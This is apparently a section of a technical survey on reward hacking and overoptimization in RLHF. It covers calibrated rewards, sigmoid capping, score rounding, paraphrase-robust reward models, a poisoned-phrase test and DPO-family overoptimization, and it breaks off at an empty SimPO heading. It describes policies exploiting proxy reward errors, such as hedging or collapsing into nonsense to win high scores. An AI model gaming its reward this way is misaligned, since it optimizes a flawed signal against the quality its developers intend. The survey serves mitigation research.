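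In practice, they estimate each rank from 100 responses sampled from the starting policy, which took about 29% of the total training time. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that every estimate for a given prompt is within 14 percentage points of the true rank. The estimate also caps the reward, since any response that outscores all 100 samples gets exactly 1.

They then trained policies with PPO at values of β from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted the win rate, as judged by a larger reward model, against the KL divergence. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rank-calibrated reward gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence than the baselines, which included PPO on the raw scores. On summarization it matched the best baseline.

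This comparison follows the equal-KL rule and uses a judge other than the training reward, so it is better evidence than most experiments on score scale. However, the judge was trained on the same preference datasets and agreed with the human labels on only 76% to 78% of pairs. Rank calibration also changes both the shape of the scores and their scale on each prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

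### The poisoned-phrase test

Balashankar and colleagues report in an appendix to the same paper that calibrated reward models are more resistant to reward hacking. They inserted a phrase at the start of the preferred responses in the training data ("Sure" for helpfulness, a refusal for harmlessness), so a reward model could learn to reward the phrase instead of the quality of the answer. They then moved the phrase to the responses that people had not preferred and measured pairwise accuracy. The calibrated models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

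This result is puzzling because exact rank calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. The calibrated model should therefore prefer the poisoned response whenever the uncalibrated model does, and their accuracies should be equal. The appendix does not explain the difference, but ties might. When ranks are estimated from 100 samples, two responses that both beat every sample get the same reward. If a tie counts as half right, it raises accuracy on pairs the model had ordered wrongly and lowers it on pairs it had ordered correctly. Ties would therefore help if the phrase misled the model on most pairs.

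The calibrated model may instead be a separate network. The paper describes training uncalibrated and calibrated reward models on the same preference data, and a second network could have learned a different ranking. The gain would then come from the new training, not from the rank transform. A third passage mentions calibrating by each prompt's median reward, which would not reorder responses either.

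The test also involved no policy optimization. It shows how much each reward model relied on a planted cue in fixed pairs, but not whether a policy trained on the calibrated reward would start more of its answers with "Sure".

### Choosing the temperature by outcomes

A developer can also choose the temperature for its effect on the gold reward, ignoring preference rates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method called HedgeTune to find the N for best-of-N, or the temperature for soft best-of-N, that gives the highest gold reward. The experiments use small proxies trained on preferences from a gold model. Under best-of-N, the gold reward eventually declined as N grew. Soft best-of-N with the tuned temperature reached a considerably higher gold reward than ordinary best-of-N.

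Fitting a temperature by preference likelihood and fitting it by outcomes can give very different temperatures. Suppose two responses are equally likely, their scores differ by 1.10, and people prefer the better one 75% of the time. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so fitting by preference likelihood gives T = 1, and a KL-penalized policy at β = 1 picks the better response 75% of the time. Always picking it would earn more gold reward, so fitting by outcomes pushes T towards zero. If a reward model ranks no better than chance, both methods flatten the scores completely. Between these extremes, the best temperature by outcomes is the one at which proxy and gold scores stop being correlated among the policy's responses. Zhu and colleagues' analysis gives the same turning point for β.

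Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune by tuning the starting policy's weight as well. Their policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x)^α · exp(w · r(x, y)),

where w is the reverse of a temperature, so a larger w makes the reward count for more. They find α and w by gradient ascent on the average gold reward over a small sample. For one test they combined a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an artificial reward model that pointed to the right answer in a chosen share of cases. The task was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with two to five options. They tuned the weights on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041.

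With α fixed at 1 and w not allowed below zero, a setup the paper describes as essentially HedgeTune, the fitted w fell to zero once the reward model's accuracy dropped to about 40%. That is roughly the accuracy of random guessing on this dataset. The reward then had no effect on the policy, so accuracy fell back to that of the starting model (63.4% when sampling) instead of dropping further as the reward model got worse. When w could be negative, accuracy rose again for very poor reward models, because an answer that such a model favors is probably wrong.

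The same thing happens in the three-answer example. On pairs from the policy trained at β = 1, where the bad answer is common, even the preference likelihood is highest at a negative temperature, which reverses the ranking. On held-out pairs from the starting policy, the best T is 15, so the need for a reversal can't be seen there. Gold labels on the policy's current outputs would therefore help either method.

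Wang and colleagues' second experiment combined four language models, using each one's average log-probability per token as a score for answers to grade-school math problems. They tuned the four weights on 200 problems and tested on 1,119. With a Gemma model writing the candidate answers, selecting the answer with the highest weighted score gave 62.8% accuracy, against 59.4% for the strongest best-of-N baseline and 43.7% for a single sample. With Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models, the tuned weights did no better than best-of-N (84.3% against 84.5%). The gains here come from reordering the answers, which is possible when weighting several scores against each other but not when tuning one temperature.

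For a single reward model, tuning by outcomes finds the peak of the gold-reward curve but doesn't raise it. It is a form of early stopping that requires gold labels. In the math task, these come easily from a known answer, but someone has to judge open-ended responses. The tuned value applies only to prompts and policies like those in the sample.

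## Capping, saturating and rounding the reward the policy sees

A temperature stretches or shrinks every score gap by the same factor, so changing it can only produce policies that some value of β would also produce. Developers can also change the relative sizes of the gaps before the policy sees the scores, by capping high scores, making them level off gradually, or rounding scores so that similar responses tie. Each of these changes discards part of what the reward model has learned, which helps only if that part is mostly error.

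### Rare, extreme errors

The theoretical case for a cap concerns the very highest scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treated the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and asked whether a KL penalty protects the policy from the error. The answer depends on how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(t·z) · P(value > z) → ∞ as z grows, for every t > 0,

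so that extreme values thin out more slowly than under any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's responses have heavy-tailed proxy scores, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting policy below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the mean true reward near its starting value. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy gets no better, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

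The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above some high z to about 1/z. For example, suppose a share 1/z³ of responses score above z. At z = 100 that is one response in a million, and raising it to one in a hundred adds about 1.5 points to the mean score and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At z = 10,000 the same gain requires only 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, where a share e^(−z) scores above z, a gain of one point requires 0.94 nats at z = 100 and almost exactly 1 nat at z = 10,000, so raising z never reduces the divergence needed.

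A cap removes this loophole. If every response's reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the mean reward to √(KL/2), which is about 0.03 at 0.002 nats. The cap has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the policy's average score leaves the loophole open, because a few enormous scores can still raise the average with almost no increase in KL divergence.

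If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, they prove the opposite, that the true reward grows without limit as β falls, provided it has no upper bound. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^(true/β) · e^(error/β), and with independent error the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward. Favoring responses with high error adds KL divergence, but the policy ends with the same true reward as if the proxy were perfect. This step requires a tail lighter than any exponential, which is stricter than their definition of light-tailed, because otherwise the optimum does not exist at small β.

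The doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent of the true reward. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except on ordinary responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean. On those, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet as the score threshold rises, the mean true reward of responses above it falls back to zero, because the top scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors.

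### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

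Sampling rarely finds the most extreme inputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using a method built for attacking language models. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, whereas the theorem describes large gains from small moves.

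The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still, the evidence changes the argument for capping. Overoptimization occurs in ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true quality are not independent. If so, a cap has to help by removing unreliable high scores, even if none of them is extremely large. Capping also carries a risk. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

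### A sigmoid around a reference response

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a smooth cap called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the starting policy writes a reference response, and the policy in training receives

R = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

averaged over several references if there are more than one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the predicted chance that the new response beats the reference.

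The design follows two principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train and cause overly aggressive updates. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because low rewards proved safer to optimize than high ones. A policy that starts at the reference model has score gaps near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Subtracting the reference score cancels any per-prompt offset. As with a cap, rescaling the scores beforehand changes the shape of the reward, so preference calibration affects that shape as well as the effective β.

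The paper's stability theorem is weaker than it seems. It bounds the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the value function predicts, by 1/(1 − γ)². At the paper's discount factor, γ = 0.999, that bound is a million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound of 1/4, because the shaped reward arrives once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1.

### What saturation costs

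A sigmoid cannot tell an inflated score from a deserved one, so real improvements far above the reference earn almost nothing. The last column gives the factor by which one more point of score raises a response's odds in the ideal policy at β = 0.1:

| Score above the reference | Shaped reward | Gain from one more point | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.231 | × 10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.150 | × 4.5 |
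| 2 | 0.88 | 0.072 | × 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.029 | × 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.011 | × 1.1 |

An excellent answer 6 points above the reference gets 0.998 and a merely good one 3 points above it gets 0.953.

The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so a low enough β again concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring response, whatever its quality, as in the three-answer example. Fu and colleagues trained with β = 0.005, where the step from 3 to 4 points still multiplies the odds by about 360. The upper bend of the sigmoid therefore hardly affects the ideal policy at that setting, and whatever PAR achieved in their experiments probably came from its effect on the course of training.

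### How PAR compared with clipping and rescaling

The main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The baselines included plain rescaling and clipping, as well as reward models trained or combined differently. After one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the starting policy:

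| Reward | What it does | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Bare score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Mean and deviation | Subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | Limits scores to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Squared-score penalty | Penalizes large scores while the reward model trains | 0.0% | 1,868 |
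| Log-sigmoid | log σ of the lead over a strong reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Minimum and maximum | Rescales the running range to 0–1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had collapsed. One such policy answered a request for slides on chip design with a nonsensical string of aerospace and silicon vocabulary. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the cap rises as the policy finds higher-scoring responses, whereas PAR's reference stays fixed.

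The minimum-and-maximum method came within four points of PAR, although it only shifts and rescales the scores, which at the optimum amounts to raising β. This casts doubt on the view that shape matters most. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate of unshaped PPO in a separate test. Much of PAR's lead over the unshaped scores may therefore come from a KL penalty that was large enough, relative to the reward, to have an effect. Fu and colleagues plotted the runs against the number of training examples, not KL divergence, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of shape. PAR did hold up better in a second pass over the data, when the win rates of weight averaging and the minimum-and-maximum method declined.

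Their calibration test gives a better reason to compress the top of the reward scale. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. Beyond that, higher predictions were only weakly related to how often the response actually won. Miscalibration was worst in the range where most of the optimization happens.

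On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as judge, PPO collapsed on the raw scores but not with PAR for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was stable either way. The benefit shrank under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function and compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Llama's final win rate was about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it, while Qwen's was slightly lower with PAR, at 0.81 against 0.84.

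Fu and colleagues take this as support for their idea that PAR works by steadying the value function. GRPO's normalization may also undo the saturation. It divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so if all the responses in a group lie on the flat part of the sigmoid, the tiny differences between them are scaled back up. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little for the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so stopping training late does less harm.

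### Rounding scores into ties

Capping shrinks the largest score differences, while rounding removes the smallest. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. If someone asks for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, the women's singles champion and either men's doubles champion are equally good answers, but a reward model will almost never score them the same. A policy can learn whatever feature separates them.

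They replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than a tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other. In their simplified theory, quality comes in whole-number levels, and a score equals the level times a constant s, plus noise of less than s/2 in either direction. This model orders every unequal pair correctly, but at zero tolerance its specificity is zero. A tolerance of e·s raises specificity to e(2 − e) and lowers discriminative ability between neighboring levels to 1 − e²/2. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when e is 2/3. Rounding scores at thresholds halfway between the levels brings both measures to 1.

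The theory does not explain why gold reward falls, because under its assumptions the highest-scoring response is always one of the best, so best-of-N sampling could never lower it. Viswanathan and colleagues instead suppose that the noise is easier for a policy to learn than real quality.

Real thresholds are unknown, so their method estimates which responses tie:

1. Score all the responses that the policy has sampled for a prompt.
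2. Score each response four more times while switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units (Monte Carlo dropout). The spread of these scores estimates the model's uncertainty.
3. Treat each score as normally distributed and compute, for every pair, the probability that the two true scores lie within a distance D of each other.
4. Merge responses into clusters, closest first, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above p*.
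5. Rank the clusters by their mean score and give them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

For example, let three responses score 12, 9 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, and take D = 10 and p* = 0.8. The first two lie within 10 points of each other with probability 99%, so they merge. The probability is 86% for the second and third but only 50% for the first and third, so the third stays separate. The first two responses therefore tie, one step above the third. If the third had scored −30, it would still be one step below, because the distance between clusters does not affect the reward.

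Viswanathan and colleagues chose D and p* using 13 handwritten prompts, and they used D = 10 for two Skywork reward models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-point gap means odds of about 22,000 to one that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A tolerance that wide makes sense only if the scores are far from calibrated.

They tested the method on the ties subset of RewardBench 2, whose prompts have one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. The tolerance was 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. The last two columns give a stricter measure from the benchmark itself, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. All figures are percentages:

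| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Rounded | Specificity, raw | Rounded | All correct answers ahead, raw | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Specificity rose for every model, and so did the average of specificity and discriminative ability. Discriminative ability fell modestly for the Skywork models and steeply for GRM, which after rounding failed to separate about one in six unequal pairs. The stricter measure dropped sharply for every model because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as a failure.

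### Small, common errors

Viswanathan and colleagues ran a simulated experiment to test whether rounding prevents exploitation. They built two preference datasets with a main goal of following precise instructions and a spurious goal of using hedged language such as "possibly" and "maybe". One dataset rewarded hedging in 10% of its pairs and the other in 20%. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, three times per setting. A program can check whether a response follows the instructions, so the experiment has a sound gold reward.

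With 20% spurious pairs, the policy trained on raw scores first improved, then followed instructions less and less while hedging more. The policy trained on rounded scores hedged only a little more than before and kept its performance on the main task. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well in the 10% dataset but failed badly in the 20% one. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping removed part of the main reward. This is consistent with how clipping works, since it reduces large score differences and leaves small ones alone, and following instructions probably produced the largest differences and hedging smaller ones. Capping suits reward models whose errors are rare and large, as in the three-answer example, while rounding suits those whose errors are small and common.

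They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO on 60,000 prompts against four existing reward models. These are its scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following on which the starting policy scored 77.5:

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, rounded | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Skywork V2 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
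| GRM | 43.5 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| ArmoRM | 53.0 | 77.8 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

Rounding helped most where training on raw scores had damaged the policy, and in most of those cases it only limited or repaired the damage. A stronger KL penalty alone gave much of the same benefit for Skywork V1 and GRM. Results on math were less consistent. With Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, the average score on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with rounding, and the spread between the three runs suggests that one collapsed. Viswanathan and colleagues compare runs at equal β, not equal KL divergence. Rounding replaces gaps of ten points or more with gaps of one, so the same β may have restrained the rounded runs more.

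### Training the reward model to ignore rewording

Rounding creates ties after the reward model has scored the responses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025; a different Wu from the one behind P3O) instead trained the reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Harmless edits then change the score only slightly, which is the kind of flatness that matters for robustness.

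They first measured how sensitive existing reward models are to changes that should not affect which response is better. Their benchmark applies 28 such changes to RewardBench pairs, including paraphrasing, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut the accuracy of one leading reward model from over 95% to 73%.

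For the remedy, they used the HelpSteer2 ratings and had a language model paraphrase each response y into ỹ. The loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α = 10. Like a temperature, this penalty can also shrink all the gaps. Suppose the scores match ratings with a variance of 1, and paraphrasing changes a score by 0.22 on average (a mean square of 0.05). Multiplying every score by two thirds then minimizes the loss, even if the model has learned nothing new about paraphrases. With a pairwise loss, where no rating fixes the scale, shrinkage would be cheaper still. Ranking tests can show whether the penalty did more than that, since shrinkage alone cannot change them. These are accuracies in percent on the original pairs and on the altered ones:

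| RewardBench category | Original, standard | Original, with penalty | Altered, standard | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty changed the rankings, so it did more than shrink the scores. With it, the model did 2 to 6 points worse on the original pairs and 3 to 4 points better on the altered ones, except in safety, which the training data did not cover. Although the model trained only on paraphrases, it also became less sensitive to the other kinds of change. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same rating helped less.

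Wu and colleagues then drew 64 responses per prompt from one starting policy and let each reward model pick the best. In a second test, they fine-tuned the policy on the picked responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the results. In every setting, outputs from the penalized reward model beat those from the standard one more often than they lost, winning up to 59% of the comparisons. Both reward models chose from 64 samples, so the best-of-N comparison holds optimization pressure constant, and a difference in score scale cannot explain the result. But it covers only one value of N, so it cannot show whether the penalty delays the point at which more optimization does harm.

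### Discounting fragile score differences

Another way to deal with unreliable differences is to estimate, for each response, how easily the reward model could have reached the opposite judgment. In GRPO-style training, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that exploitation often starts when an advantage has the wrong sign.

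They ask how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to flip the sign. Because that layer is linear, the answer is exact:

radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the advantage, h the response's hidden state and h̄ the group's average hidden state. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − threshold/radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but one lies 10 units from the average hidden state and the other 40. Their radii are 0.2 and 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 the weights are 0.5 and −1. The policy learns to produce the unusual response less often, although its score is just as high.

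The threshold is a quantile of the radii in each batch, so the scale of the scores doesn't affect the method. The quantile also fixes the share of responses that get a reversed update (40% in one experiment). Reversing updates is a much stronger intervention than the description "down-weighting" suggests.

Ono and colleagues tested it with gold models whose preferences trained the proxies. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to a human-written reference on TL;DR (summarizing forum posts), or to AlpacaFarm's reference answers:

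| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia, 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen, 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen, 3 billion | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

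The gains were largest for the smallest proxies and those trained on the least preference data. On TL;DR with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a method that steers the policy towards responses the reward model can score reliably did better, at 78.3%. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

They also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for the smallest policy, which most work on reshaped rewards does not do. Under ordinary training, gold reward peaked near 100 nats and then declined. SignCert-PO reached a higher gold reward with less KL divergence and then held it. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under ordinary training but stayed near 60% with SignCert-PO. Both methods collapsed at β = 0.001, so SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty.

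These results do not show that policies exploit small score differences themselves. A radius can be small because the advantage is small or because the hidden state is unusual, and Ono and colleagues suspect that exploitation favors unusual responses with large advantages. Rounding would not remove those advantages. Ono and colleagues' method also corrects only signs, so one greatly overrated response can still raise the group's average and give good responses a negative advantage.

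## Margins in methods that train the policy directly on preferences

Capping and rounding act on the scores of a separate reward model, which direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use. DPO trains the policy on the preference pairs by supervised learning and samples no new responses. Its loss still depends on a score gap between the two responses in each pair, and the shape of that loss influences how far training moves the policy.

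### The implicit reward

DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of score gaps. Any policy π can therefore serve as a reward model with the score β · log(π/π₀), which researchers call its implicit reward. The implicit gap between the chosen and the rejected response is

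Δr = β · (log[π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x)] − log[π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)]).

DPO trains the policy's weights by putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, so widening the gap directly changes the policy. With a separate reward model, a developer can rescale the scores or choose another β before any policy trains on them, but DPO has no such step.

### Three loss shapes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, treat DPO and two related methods as one procedure with different losses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) squares the distance between the gap and a target of 1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss with a margin of 1. The last four columns show how strongly each loss widens a gap of a given size, with negative numbers for a pull back:

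| Method | Loss | Gap 0 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δr) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − Δr) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (Δr − 1)² | 2 | 1 | −2 | −8 |

DPO's push fades but never stops, SLiC's stops at the margin, and only IPO pulls wide gaps back.

The best gap also depends on how often people agree. If they prefer y₁ at a rate p, IPO's expected loss is p(Δr − 1)² + (1 − p)(Δr + 1)², which is lowest at 2p − 1:

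| True win rate | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 100% | none | 1 or more | 1 |

IPO's gaps thus stay finite and still reflect how much people agree. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains this by writing IPO as KL-penalized training in which a response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a random response from the starting policy. Rank calibration uses the same probability, but with a reward model's preferences instead of people's.

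*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes DPO's overoptimization to its unbounded implicit reward, which can outweigh the KL term. A bounded reward can also outweigh the KL term if β is low enough.

A fixed target also has drawbacks. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a 10-nat shift in the log odds of every pair. If the starting policy favors the rejected response by 15 nats, a policy with zero loss still favors it by 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) covers the general case. The targets can also conflict. Suppose the target for each pair is 1 point. If the data show only that A beats B and B beats C, IPO puts A and C 2 points apart. Adding a comparison in which A beats C shrinks that distance to 1.33, because the target for that pair is also 1.

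DPO's lack of a target for the gap matters because preference data usually contain one label per pair, so a large policy can fit every preference as if it were unanimous. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that if no response appears in two pairs and the policy can set each response's probability freely, DPO's loss approaches its minimum only as every implicit reward gap goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. A higher β only slows this growth.

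### The overoptimization curves of Rafailov and colleagues

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether these methods overoptimize as training against a reward model does. They used 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR summarization data and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC for one pass over the pairs at each of seven values of β, saving checkpoints along the way. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, and they used the win rate in place of a gold reward.

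For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a low β typically peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, while the KL divergence kept rising. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b · log d) with d = √KL, also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support the rise and fall in win rates more firmly than they support either formula.

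IPO overoptimized less than DPO, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, although its loss stops widening the gap once it reaches 1. IPO's advantage is hard to interpret because its policies ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, as expected from a loss that is minimized at smaller gaps. A policy that stops at a lower KL divergence has less opportunity to decline. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage would remain at equal KL divergence.

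The size of β may explain why the hinge helped so little. At β = 0.01, a shift of 20 nats in a pair's log odds changes the implicit reward gap by only 0.2. Over that shift, DPO's gradient falls by 10% from its initial size, IPO's by 20% and SLiC's not at all. All three losses are therefore nearly linear over this range, and SLiC's hinge doesn't reach its margin until the shift is 100 nats.

The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with policy quality for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better at predicting policy quality. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) likewise shows that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate.

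Rafailov and colleagues also tested a correction for DPO's tendency to produce ever longer answers. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policies still overoptimized.

### Where the probability goes

DPO does not search for responses that a reward model overrates, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss constrains only the gaps in implicit reward between responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and annotators compared only the first two, preferring each once. The DPO loss is lowest when those two have equal implicit rewards. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 50% satisfies this, and so does one that gives them equal probabilities close to zero and the third response a probability close to 100%.

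Lowering the implicit rewards of only the two compared responses by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, as a per-prompt offset does in a separate reward model. Unlike such an offset, it moves probability to responses that nobody has judged. IPO doesn't prevent this either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near its starting value, but not the probability of either one.

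Rafailov and colleagues showed the effect on a small decision tree with a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so a finite target for the gap did not prevent the effect.

Some later losses also constrain the individual responses. Cal-DPO, as given in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), adds squared terms that pull the chosen response's log-ratio log(π/π₀) towards 1/(2β) and the rejected response's towards −1/(2β). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead penalizes changes in the total probability of the responses seen for a prompt.

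### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarization experiment with a gold reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. At β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Adding a supervised loss or a length correction did not prevent the decline, but χPO, which penalizes distance from the starting policy more strongly, avoided it.

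They explain the decline by expanding the loss around a gap of zero. The first term pushes the gap wider, and the second penalizes its square. This squared penalty would act like a KL penalty if the pairs came from the current policy. Because the pairs come from the starting policy, it acts less like one as the policy moves away, and it starts to lower the probability of both training responses. SLiC has no squared penalty because its hinge loss is linear around zero.

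Their remedy weights each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to produce the pair's two responses, with a limit on the weight. As the policy moves away from the data, the weights shrink and training nearly stops, at about 30 nats in their runs. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

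Other work also finds the decline in larger models. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on TL;DR won well under half of its comparisons with the model it started from by the second pass over the data. The paper's SquaredPO, which replaces the KL divergence underlying DPO with another divergence, avoided this and was more robust than χPO. The outcome therefore depends on how the implicit reward varies with π/π₀ as well as on the shape of the DPO loss.

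### SimPO's target margin

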